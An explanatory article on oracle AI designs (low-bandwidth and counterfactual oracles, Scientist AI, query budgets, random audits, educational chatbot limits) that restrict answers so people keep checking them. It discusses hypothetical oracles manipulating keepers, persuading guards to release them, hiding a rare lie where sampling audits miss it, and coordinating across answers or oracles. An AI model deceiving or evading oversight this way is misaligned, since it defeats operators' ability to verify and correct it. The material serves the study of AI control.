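# Oracle AI that limits or delays its answers so that people keep checking them

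## What an oracle AI is and why its answers would be restricted

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that can only answer questions. It cannot send emails, move money or run machines, so it affects the world only when people read its answers and act on them. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, took up the idea as a way to use a machine far more intelligent than its makers without letting it act freely in the world. Such an oracle is still a proposal. Some proposals also restrict the answers, for instance by shortening them, limiting their number, delaying them or leaving part of the work to the reader, so that people keep interpreting and checking what they get.

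Imagine that a hospital has an AI system more capable than any of its staff and wants to know whether to move its heart patients from one blood thinner to another. If the system is an agent, meaning an AI that carries out tasks, the hospital gives it a goal such as fewer strokes and fewer bleeds. The system then rewrites the standing orders in the pharmacy software, books the blood tests and messages the wards. A doctor who disagrees has to notice and step in. If the system is an oracle, it only answers the question, and the patients stay on the old drug until someone on the staff decides to switch them. Staff who are too busy or doubtful to act therefore hold up the change, whereas with an agent they would have let it through.

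That protection is only as good as the staff's judgment, and the system is assumed to know more about blood thinners than they do. Most of the difficulty with oracles comes from this gap in knowledge.

The safety literature is about superintelligent oracles, but the word also has a more modest meaning. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, distinguish the superintelligent question-answerer from a domain-specific oracle, a component that answers queries in only one field. Their example is the computer algebra program, which returns integrals and derivatives on request. Such programs have existed for decades, and nobody worries that they will manipulate their users.

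### The Oxford proposal

In the standard treatment, *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

The main concern is that an oracle could manipulate people through what it says. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, compares the oracle to a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. Such a committee could offer its keepers an end to disease or poverty, exploit their rivalries, or give them a useful technology with a hidden flaw. It could also become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off. The paper's only evidence about persuasion is a set of role-plays by Eliezer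 Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He played a confined AI, and the people guarding him stood to gain ten dollars if they kept him in. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five attempts. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, since the guards had almost nothing at stake, but a real oracle should also be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

The companion paper argues for building an oracle because people with different values could agree on what a safe one should do. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want a different set of values in an AI that acts for itself, but all of them could accept an oracle that stays in its box and answers accurately. A specification that leaves out most of human ethics should also be much shorter, and therefore easier to get right. This argument has some merit, but "accurately" leaves a lot unspecified. Two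 accurate summaries of the same drug trial can push a hospital committee in opposite directions, depending on which side effects come first.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom sort the ways of controlling an oracle into three groups:

- **Capability control** limits what the oracle can do. Part of this is physical: a sealed box, no limbs, no apparatus with moving parts. The companion paper prefers crude barriers to clever ones, since a machine might hack an advanced lock but cannot kick down a wall. The rest concerns information. Operators can wipe the oracle's memory after each run, which hinders long-term plans, or narrow what it may output. Restricting what goes in looks less useful, because a superintelligence could infer a great deal from the question itself and its keepers would never know how much they had given away.
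- **Motivational control** tries to make the oracle want the right things. There is an awkward trade-off here. Teaching a system to behave through rewards is comparatively easy, but afterwards it is hard to tell what the system has learned. A goal that programmers write out explicitly is easier to check and far harder to write. Even a rule such as "stay in the box" needs a definition of what counts as the oracle, which has to cover every copy of its code and every slightly altered copy.
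- **Checks and balances** aim to catch bad behaviour early. They include tests of randomly chosen answers, and forbidden temptations left lying around to see whether the oracle takes them, a trick that would probably fail against anything very intelligent. Operators can also put one question to several differently built oracles that cannot communicate. A lie then works only if all of them hit on the same lie.

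Restricting an oracle's answers is a form of capability control. The companion paper predicts that further study of capability control will yield little, because people already have a good idea of how to do it, and that motivational control will bring larger gains. This may be right about physical confinement, but it is much less obvious for answers, because the effect of restricting them depends on what the reader does next, which the paper does not examine.

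In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles with "genies", which carry out commands, and "sovereigns", which pursue broad aims on their own initiative. He also worried that a very capable oracle would give great power to whoever gets to ask the questions. This concern is minor when a hospital uses the oracle, but not when a ministry asks it about rivals.

### Scientist AI

Newer work tries to build a system that never acquires motives. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed one such system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories to explain data, and another answers questions from those theories. Both explicitly estimate their uncertainty. They intend Scientist AI to be non-agentic, meaning that it pursues no goals in the world. They see it as a research tool, a guardrail that vets the actions other AI systems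 propose, and a help in building still more capable AI safely. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalize the idea of an oracle AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability of y given x. The estimate is meant to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a prior and updating on all the training data.

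Two requirements are supposed to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. The first applies to the training data, where a sentence from a manufacturer's website must appear as "the manufacturer claimed that drug B is safer", not as the fact that drug B is safer. This trains the system to explain why people claim things and gives it less incentive to imitate them. The second, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, is that training must not reward the Predictor for what happens in the world after it answers, so training should give it no incentive to learn to steer its readers.

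From these and some further assumptions, they derive an upper bound of C × R on the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The case that R and C are small rests only on the argument that serious harm would take many coordinated errors and that training gives no push toward them. So far, the step that relabels the data has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

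Bengio and colleagues contrast their approach, Scientist AI, with older work on oracles, which they describe as trying to contain a superintelligence that is already fully formed. Scientist AI is a non-agentic system that answers questions. Unlike a restricted oracle, it does not cap the number of questions, require short answers or impose a waiting period. It withholds an answer only if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the predicted probability of a specified harm by more than a set threshold. Otherwise it gives its answer as a probability, and it can add the chain of statements behind it. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues wanted people to be able to ask for a deeper justification of each argument, which would give them more to examine.

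LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to this work, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources in July. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to monitor other AI systems and block harmful actions, rather than to answer questions from users such as hospitals.

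Even if all of this works and the hospital's system has no goals involving its staff, it could still be wrong about blood thinners. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean calibrated and non-strategic, which allows for error. Their guarantee doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, so someone would still have to notice those mistakes.

### Manipulation and inattention

Two groups of researchers, who usually have different kinds of system in mind, give different reasons for restricting what an oracle may answer. People in AI safety fear that the system may have aims of its own and could use any sentence it writes to influence the reader, so they restrict its answers to give it fewer opportunities. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use software, mostly assume that the system has no such aims. Their concern is that users have noticed it is usually right and stopped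 looking closely, so they restrict its answers to make users think.

A restriction that makes it harder for an oracle to manipulate people can also make its answers harder to check. If the hospital asks whether to switch drugs and the oracle may only reply "yes" or "no", the reply carries at most one bit of information, which is too little to convey flattery, false urgency or a slanted reading of the trials. But it also gives the hospital's pharmacist no reasoning to examine, so she has to either redo the whole analysis herself or take the answer on trust.

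Suppose the oracle now writes three pages. It cites four trials, and on the second page it assumes that the patients have normal kidneys. The pharmacist knows that a third of her patients don't, so she finds the error in ten minutes. But if the system were pursuing a goal of its own that the switch served, it would have selected the evidence in those pages to persuade her.

If the hospital instead holds the three pages back until the pharmacist has written down her own view, she will probably read them more critically, but the delay does not make the pages any less slanted.

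The two problems overlap in one place. Sarma and Hay point out that an oracle could manipulate its user by giving answers that are difficult to verify, which would let it pursue a complicated plan unnoticed. A user who can easily check answers has some defence against a dishonest system as well as a mistaken one, but less against a system that misleads her with true statements.

### What it costs to check

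Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Both need counting, because an intervention that reduces one often increases the other.

In a hypothetical year, the hospital asks the oracle 1,000 questions and it answers 950 correctly. The staff accept 935 of the answers, of which 45 are wrong, and reject the other 65, of which 60 are right.

| | Staff accept | Staff reject | Total |
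|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 890 | 60 | 950 |
| Wrong answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |

The staff accepted 45 of the oracle's 50 wrong answers, so overreliance is 90%, and rejected 60 of its 950 correct answers, so underreliance is about 6%. They look reasonably vigilant because they rejected 65 answers, more than the oracle got wrong, but they stopped only five errors. They must also replace the 60 correct answers they rejected. If six of those replacements are wrong, the hospital ends the year with at least 51 errors, one more than if the staff had accepted every answer.

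Automation bias is one cause of overreliance. Psychologists use the term for people's tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves and to stop seeking or heeding evidence against it. Overreliance is an outcome, and it can happen without any bias, as when a careful reader accepts a mistake because they lack the knowledge to spot it.

A reader may also accept wrong answers because checking is not worth her time. Verification cost is the time and effort a person needs to find out whether an answer is right. Suppose it is two hours per answer in the hospital, and a full check always finds the error. Checking all 1,000 answers takes 2,000 hours and finds 50 errors, or 40 hours per error. If an undetected error does damage worth 100 hours of staff time, checking saves more time than it takes. But if a better oracle gets only 10 answers in 1,000 wrong, the same checking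 takes 200 hours per error. A sensible manager then cuts the checking, and does so sooner if a neighbouring hospital has already cut its own and treats patients faster. The oracle has become more reliable, but each remaining error is more likely to get through, even though nobody is biased or lazy. A wrong answer that the oracle gave deliberately would also be more likely to get through.

A designer who wants people to keep checking an oracle's answers under these conditions can restrict them in five ways. The first is to limit their length. At the extreme, a low-bandwidth oracle may only choose from a short list of answers that people fixed in advance. The second is to set a query budget, which caps the number of questions in a given period and might leave people time to fully check a random few answers. The third is to delay an answer, either for some time or until the reader has committed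 to a view. The fourth is to give ambiguous or partial answers, which the reader has to interpret or finish. The fifth is to allow only questions whose answers people are able to check.

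## Short answers: restricting how much an oracle can say

In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that operators could limit an oracle to three replies: "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each reply would carry at most about 1.6 bits. They also pointed out that an oracle can still steer people through its choice of answer, because people act on the content of an answer however short it is. If a finance ministry asks whether a certain bank will survive the month, a published "no" may start a run on the bank.

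Later designs therefore control what the oracle gains from an answer as well as how much it can say. They are meant to prevent manipulation, not to make readers more attentive.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises a reward. At least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it, and release would earn it more reward than any honest answer. An oracle free to choose any output would therefore choose that one. Armstrong and O'Rourke reason that a design that is safe in this case should also be safe in easier ones.

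The low-bandwidth oracle takes away the free choice. One question runs as follows:

1. People draw up a list L of allowed answers and leave out anything that might lead to a release.
2. The oracle picks one answer, o, from the list.
3. People read the answer, act on it and observe what happens.
4. They pay the oracle a reward R(o) that depends on the result, and the episode ends.

People can make the list safe by inspecting every entry, which is feasible for a list of companies or drugs, or they can estimate the length K of the shortest harmful message and allow every shorter message. The second method lets the oracle express far more, but it depends on guessing how little text a superintelligence would need to do harm, and it is hard to see what anyone would base that guess on.

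An answer counts as "short" if the list L has few entries, since choosing one conveys at most log₂|L| bits. If people write 32 three-page reports and the oracle only points to one of them, it conveys at most 5 bits, however long the report is.

The fourth step matters as much as the first. Armstrong and O'Rourke require the reward to be episodic, so the oracle gains nothing from what happens after the current question. Otherwise it could increase its reward through a series of answers that are harmful only in combination.

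Their example of a reward concerns the stock market. The list contains companies, the question is which stock will do best over the next week, and the reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

The paper does not define r(o), but the formula makes sense if r(o) is the chosen stock's rank at the end of the week. With five stocks, naming the winner earns 1, naming the runner-up earns 0.75 and naming the worst earns 0.

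Even this simple rule can mislead a reader. Suppose stock A finishes first half the time and last half the time, while stock B always finishes second. The oracle's average reward is 0.5 for naming A and 0.75 for naming B, so it names B. The operators asked which stock would do best, and the oracle named the only one that is certain not to. They could fix this by giving a reward of 1 for naming the first-place stock and 0 otherwise, but they would first have to notice the problem, and a one-letter answer doesn't reveal it.

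Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could infer the reward without being told, so people could use it for goals they recognise only when they see them. This would extend what the oracle can do, but it makes the difficulty above worse. The oracle may answer a different question from the one its readers meant, and a one-word answer is too short to reveal the mismatch.

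### Answers that change the outcome

People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer before the outcome arrives, so the answer can affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want questions that are "top answer preserving". They add a blank answer, ∅, to the list, which stands for the oracle saying nothing. Writing 𝔼 for the expected value, the condition is

arg max 𝔼[R(o′) | o = ∅] = arg max 𝔼[R(o′)],

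where o′ ranges over the list L. The left side is the answer that would deserve the highest reward if the oracle had stayed silent. The right side is the answer that earns the highest reward when the oracle does speak. If they are the same, speaking has not changed which answer is best.

Suppose three stocks are on the list, and the oracle earns 1 if its choice finishes first and 0 otherwise. A and B are large companies. C is a tiny one whose price jumps as soon as a trusted source recommends it.

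| Stock | Chance of finishing first if the oracle is silent | Chance of finishing first if the oracle names it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 65% |
| B | 30% | 35% |
| C | 10% | 95% |

A is the best answer if the oracle stays silent, but C is the best if it speaks, so the condition fails. The oracle names C, investors buy it, C performs best that week, and the operators who check the result record a correct prediction. If the recommendation had raised C's chance to only 20%, A would have remained the best answer and the condition would have held, even though the oracle would still have moved prices a little.

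This is a problem for anyone who relies on scoring answers afterwards, because the score is highest when the oracle caused what it predicted. The operators also can't easily test the condition in advance, since they would need to know the middle column, and they see what happens under silence only when the oracle is silent.

A prediction can also make itself false. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) considers how likely this is for a recognised oracle with a large influence on the market. A hospital would have the same problem if it asked an oracle whether a ward will have an outbreak next month. Suppose that after a "yes" the staff clean so thoroughly that the risk falls to 10%, and after a "no" they relax and it rises to 80%. Either answer would probably be wrong.

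A probability would work better here. If the true risk falls steadily from 80% to 10% as the announced risk rises from 0 to 100%, then announcing 47% makes the true risk 47%. This is the only accurate answer, but the hospital has ruled it out by allowing only "yes" or "no". Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast that stays accurate once announced a fixed point, and note that at least one always exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast.

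There may also be too many fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate once published. The natural way to reward a forecaster is a proper scoring rule, under which honest forecasts score highest on average as long as they don't influence the event, but this forecast does influence it. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a standard choice, and their formula for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.82, so the rule doesn't favor the one that probably leaves the bank standing. The highest-scoring forecast is 100%, at about 0.89, even though it slightly overstates the resulting 94.6% chance of a run.

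That result depends on a forecaster that takes its own influence into account. For such forecasters, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always makes the fixed point the best report, and in their toy simulation errors above 5 to 10% were common. For events with two outcomes, they can design rules that bring the best forecast as close as they like to a fixed point, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. With three or more outcomes, this is impossible. This is a real but modest argument for yes-or-no questions, because the rules make the forecast accurate but don't determine which of several accurate forecasts the oracle will bring about.

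### Adding up short answers

Suppose the operators believe any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Armstrong and O'Rourke consider getting around the limit by asking one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5.

Even if people have vetted all 32 messages each oracle can choose from, nobody has vetted the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations a reader could receive from the two. Limiting each answer does not limit the total information an oracle can give unless people also cap the number of questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million cases, and the hospital that asks 1,000 such questions a year receives up to 1,000 bits.

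Whether this is dangerous depends on when the operators settle the rewards. If they can verify the first half of the answer on its own, they reward the first oracle and end its episode before starting the second, so the first gains nothing from what the second says. If they need the second half to judge the first, both rewards remain open at the same time, and the two oracles could earn more by each contributing part of something harmful. A single oracle rewarded over several questions has the same opportunity.

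Some questions can be split into parts so that people can check each answer before asking for the next. An engineer looking for a break in a cable with 1,024 segments can ask which block of 32 contains it, test that block to check the answer, and then ask which segment in the block is broken. A chemist looking for the best of 1,024 compounds can also divide them into blocks of 32, but no quick test shows whether a given block contains the best one. To check the oracle's first answer, she would have to test compounds from every block, which would leave her with little need for the oracle.

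Settling the rewards in between removes a motive but doesn't reduce the amount of information that reaches people, so the operators still rely on the oracle to care only about the current reward. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call this property myopia. They think it may well arise by default when developers train a system to make separate predictions, but they know of no way to guarantee it or test for it. A system that cares about later questions can behave the same as a myopic one during training. This seems to me the weakest point of the design, since the operators write the reward rule but can't tell what the system has learned from it.

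### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design puts no limit on length and instead changes when the oracle gets paid. Once the oracle has produced its answer, a random draw decides, with some small probability, that nobody will ever read it. They call this the erasure event, E. An automatic system then waits for the true outcome F, compares it with the hidden answer o and pays the reward. In all other cases the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do they read what it wrote. The reward is

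R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)².

The factor I_E makes the reward zero whenever somebody reads the answer. The oracle therefore maximises its reward by reporting 𝔼[F | E], the expected outcome if nobody reads the answer. An unread answer has no influence, so the oracle gains nothing from steering readers. If asked for each stock's chance of winning the week, it would report the 60%, 30% and 10% in the middle column of the table above.

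If the hospital erases one answer in 100 and asks 1,000 questions a year, it has to handle about ten of them without the oracle's help and also find out the right answer to each. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The staff also must not put the erased question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to break this rule, since they will want answers to all their questions and can always rephrase one.

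Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design by training a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If the prediction was public, the company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the profit the network had predicted. The network learned only from erased episodes.

Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its error on public predictions did not. If a company would make 6 when nobody saw a forecast, the trained network predicts 6, investors respond, and the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5, because 4.2 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The network is doing what its designers intended, but an auditor who compares public predictions with results would count its prediction as wrong for every profitable company. The error is harmless for some purposes, such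 as ranking companies, because publishing all the forecasts raises every profit by the same 30%. The experiment shows what a network learns from this reward, but it is not evidence about safety, because a network this small could not have manipulated anyone under any reward.

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to either design. In the announcement, *Contest*, he concedes that making an oracle safe means people can no longer ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify terms. In his example, a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects asks a low-bandwidth oracle to name a team. The funder supports that team and another picked at random, and rewards the oracle if the named team has done better after a year. With a counterfactual oracle, the funder commits to funding two random teams if an erasure happens, and asks which team would most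 consistently beat the others.

According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle had it report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. One entry asked for the best posts that would appear on a research forum and rewarded the oracle for similarity to the posts that people actually wrote after an erasure. Such an answer contains arguments, which a reader can check as she would a colleague's. But because the oracle is rewarded for similarity, it would reproduce the posters' mistakes along with their insights.

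Other participants objected that another AI might have written some of the predicted posts to manipulate people. The entrant suggested using a private forum. More generally, the world without the oracle's answer may go badly, and a long forecast would bring text from that world into this one. Participants proposed keeping forecasts short and, after each erasure, pausing the use of oracles for as long as the forecast period. Both would make the oracle less useful for slow research, where people would want its help most.

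### The wrong world, and other oracles

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who asks the counterfactual question intends to read the answer, so the premise that nobody will read it is false. When the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer "describes the wrong world". In the company example above, the oracle says 6 and the investor sees 7.8.

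Heitzig accepts that answers influence people, which is why people ask for them. He wants to remove the oracle's freedom to choose among several self-fulfilling answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced. He proposes that the oracle report a range chosen by a rule set in advance. In simple cases, the range runs from the outcome that would follow if the oracle gave no answer to the fixed point that a reader would reach by repeatedly updating the forecast. If investors respond to a range no more extremely than to the values inside it, this gives 6 to 10.5 for the company, and the true profit falls within that range.

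The rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but the answer may not be very useful. Under one version, which treats all the self-fulfilling values equally, the oracle tells the founder that her chance of success is between 10% and 90%, which almost nothing that happens to her company could show to be wrong.

Other oracles cause a different problem. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* tells operators not to consult a second oracle after an erasure, but operators can't control what other people's oracles publish. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its forecast as if nobody will read it, but takes into account that people will read the other's.

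In the company example, if the first oracle forecasts 6, the second expects investors to react to that and forecasts 7.8. The first then takes 7.8 into account and forecasts 8.88, and the forecasts continue towards 10.5. Each oracle follows its own rule perfectly, but together they arrive at the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to avoid. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) likewise questions whether there could be a single, isolated oracle in practice.

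Developers could respond by using the same random draw to decide when to hide all their oracles' answers, but competitors would have to cooperate closely. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the oracle would have to predict a world in which oracles do not and cannot exist. They know of no way to train an oracle to do this, because no such world is available to score its answers against. Forecasts about such a world would also often be of little use in ours. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead puts predictors in zero-sum competition, where one gains only what another loses. A predictor then has no incentive to make the world easier to predict, because that would help its rival as well.

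Bengio and colleagues address self-fulfilling predictions by separating prediction from selection. Their Predictor only estimates what would happen if the system released a given answer, and training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. When several answers would each come true if released, separate software chooses among them using written criteria that people can audit. This makes the choice visible, which is better than leaving it to the oracle, but someone still has to decide which future the criteria should favour. Their guarantee covers a single Predictor, and they leave interactions between several to future work.

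### Checking a short answer

A short answer from a fixed list is easy to score once the outcome is known, but the shorter the list, the more correct answers it takes to show that the oracle is reliable. Random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right on average, so one correct answer only doubles the odds that the oracle is perfect rather than guessing. A correct choice among 1,024 equally likely options multiplies those odds by 1,024, which is as much evidence as ten correct yes-or-no answers.

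Scoring also requires a comparison. If the hospital follows a "yes" and moves all its patients to the new blood thinner, it never learns how they would have done on the old one. It can copy the research funder and leave a randomly chosen group on the old drug, but that is a clinical trial, which would have answered the question without an oracle. The oracle is more useful when there are a million candidates and the hospital can test only a few, because it can narrow down the candidates for people to test.

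None of this helps the pharmacist on the day she has to decide. Suppose she is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the oracle on 95%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the oracle is right in about 83% of cases (0.19 out of 0.23). If the oracle had given reasons, she might have found the mistaken assumption about kidneys and known that this was one of the 17% of disagreements in which she was right. If it answers only "yes" and she can't test the answer directly, as she could test a proof, her best policy is to defer to the oracle whenever they disagree, which means her own judgment never changes what the hospital does.

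## Query budgets: restricting how many questions are asked

A query budget caps the number of questions the pharmacist can ask, which should leave her enough time to go through her three pages of reasoning. A fixed list of answers would not let her keep those pages. The budget mainly addresses inattention, but it also gives a manipulative oracle fewer chances to influence anyone.

The right size for a budget depends on how much checking people can do. If they have T minutes a day and each answer takes v minutes to check, they can check T / v answers a day. All the hospital figures below are illustrative, and the questions are simpler than the ones that took two hours each. A pharmacist who spends her entire 480-minute workday checking answers can check 40 at 12 minutes each. If her colleagues ask 400 questions a day, she can either check one answer in ten for the full 12 minutes or spend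 72 seconds on every answer.

Even 40 is too many if she also has to replace the wrong answers. If 5% are wrong and replacing one takes an hour, she spends an average of 12 + 0.05 × 60 = 15 minutes on each answer, and the budget falls to 32.

With 400 questions in a day, she could fully check one answer in ten or skim every answer for 72 seconds. If a full check always finds the error, the first approach catches 10% of the errors on average, so skimming does better only if it finds more than one error in ten. A skim might catch a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten, but she needed ten minutes to find the mistaken assumption about kidneys. A deceptive oracle could also put its errors where a skim would miss them.

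A budget of 40 avoids the problem, but it leaves 360 questions a day for the staff to answer alone. Suppose the staff get one in five of those wrong, as the pharmacist did with yes-or-no questions, while the oracle gets one in twenty wrong.

| Arrangement | Oracle errors that get through | Staff errors on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, 40 answers checked | 18 | 0 |
| 40 questions, all answers checked | 0 | 72 |

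The budget has quadrupled the number of errors. It is still worthwhile if an undetected oracle error does more than four times as much damage as a staff error, which could happen if the oracle repeats one mistake across every ward or makes it deliberately. The budget is also worthwhile if people were asking many questions that nobody needed answered. If fewer than 90 of the 360 matter, the staff make fewer than 18 errors on them. But a strict budget on useful questions is not worthwhile if the oracle is honest, more accurate than the staff and no more harmful when it errs.

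### Checking a random sample

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes an alternative that needs no limit on the number of questions. Operators ask only what they could work out themselves, given enough time. Once the oracle has answered, they pick perhaps a thousand answers at random and check those exhaustively. They must not choose the test questions beforehand, because an oracle that can deduce which questions are tests may answer them differently. The paper presumes that operators would terminate an oracle they caught behaving dangerously. Under a strict version of the rule, they would also reject every unchecked answer if a single checked one is false.

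The statistics are simple. If a share p of all the answers is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 1,000 this gives p ≈ 0.3%, or approximately 3/n. If the true error rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty samples of this size would contain no errors. At 40 checks a day, the pharmacist needs 25 working days to examine the 1,000 answers, whether the oracle has given 10,000 answers or ten million.

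However, the bound applies to the rate of false answers, and 0.3% of 100,000 answers is 300. An oracle with harmful goals may need only one false answer to do harm. The next table gives the chance that a sample of 1,000 of the 100,000 answers includes at least one false answer.

| False answers among 100,000 | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 299 | 95% |

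This audit will almost certainly catch a sloppy oracle but miss one that tells one lie in 100,000 answers. To have a 95% chance of examining that lie, the pharmacist would have to check 95,000 answers, which would take her more than nine years.

The companion paper suggests that the risk of getting caught might also push the oracle towards better behaviour. Suppose the oracle gains G from a successful lie and loses L if it is caught. If operators check a share s of the answers, the oracle gains on average by lying whenever (1 − s)G > sL. With s at 1%, the audit deters a single lie only if L is at least 99 times G. Termination might be that large a loss for an oracle that cares about many future questions, but the low-bandwidth design deliberately gives the oracle no stake in them.

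Operators can improve their odds of catching a harmful lie by checking some kinds of answer more often. If only 500 of the 100,000 answers could do serious harm, they can check all 500 and spend the rest of their time on a random sample of the others. This is a large improvement, but it requires people to recognise the dangerous answers, and an oracle that knows the rule would put its lie in an answer that looks trivial.

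Another problem with the strict rejection rule is that honest systems make mistakes. An oracle that is wrong once in 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of at least one error in the sample, so operators would usually throw out 100,000 answers even though 99,900 are right. They could tolerate a few errors instead (one error in 1,000 raises the upper bound to about 0.47%), but they would then have to decide whether each error was a mistake or a lie. They also have to withhold all the answers until the audit is over, so that people don't act on answers that are later rejected.

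When an AI gives few enough answers, people can check all of them instead of a sample. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, ran a randomized trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools. An AI model drafted messages to students working on mathematics, and expert tutors revised each draft until they would have been happy to send it themselves. These students did at least as well on every measured learning outcome as students who chatted with human tutors. The arrangement suits cases where an expert can judge a message by reading it, but tutors still have to read every message, so the AI can't take on more conversations than they can follow.

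### Limits in use

The easiest query limits to find in practice come from education, and they serve purposes other than keeping the number of questions within people's capacity to check the answers. The best documented one is in CS50, Harvard University's introductory computer science course, which gives students a chatbot called the CS50 Duck. *Teaching CS50 with AI*, by Liu, Zenke and colleagues, describes the 2023 version, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each student started with ten hearts, spent one per interaction and got one back every three minutes.

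A persistent student can therefore ask about 30 questions in the first hour and 20 in every hour after that. Average use rose from 5 prompts per user per day to 15 over the second half of 2023, so the allowance limits bursts of questions but hardly affects the total on a typical day. In the long run, it limits students to an average of one question every three minutes, which may be enough time to try out a suggestion about a short program.

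Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the limit: the course paid about five cents per prompt, and they wanted students to think before asking, phrase their questions precisely and take breaks from hard problems. Some students asked for a looser limit, but the developers declined to remove it. Liu and colleagues report no comparison between students with and without the limit, so it is unclear from their data whether it made anyone more thoughtful.

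In summer 2023 the course posted 64 of the Duck's answers on the class discussion forum, and a senior staff member from outside the development team reviewed all of them. The reviewer judged 22 of the 25 answers about course material correct, and 30 of the 39 about administrative matters. The strict rejection rule would have discarded all 64. The staff kept the tool and could still endorse, amend or delete its forum answers, which is sensible when a wrong answer wastes an hour of a student's time.

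That autumn the Duck posted 180 answers on the forum and the staff endorsed 70. The other 110 were not necessarily wrong, since the staff may not have reviewed them all.

Other courses use limits too. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces rules that make students wait ten seconds after every five questions, to keep access fair. This wait may stop one student from hogging the system, but it is too short to check anything. *SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) describes a tutor for computer science students at Ashoka University in India that combines daily limits with required reflection and a filter for badly formed questions. Within two to three weeks, students went from making vague requests to breaking problems into parts, and more than 75% wrote substantive reflections. The limits may have contributed, but students also had to write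 reflections and well-formed questions to use the system.

No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have capped the number of questions for some people and not for others, and compared how many wrong answers each group caught. The nearest is an experiment on learning chess. According to *Research platform overview*, a page on the project's website, more than 200 chess club members trained on the same app for 12 weeks. Everyone received automatic tips from an AI system, and one group could also request help that revealed the solution. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the players who could request help improved by 30% and the others by 64%.

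This is a large difference, but the experiment compared help on request with no help on request, so it can't show what a limit such as five requests per game would do. It also measured how well people learned chess, whereas a query budget is supposed to make them better at spotting bad advice. More usefully, INSEAD Knowledge reports that the players with help on request knew they were relying on it too much and kept increasing their use anyway. If the same is true of hospital staff, telling them to ask fewer questions won't work, and somebody else will have to set the limit.

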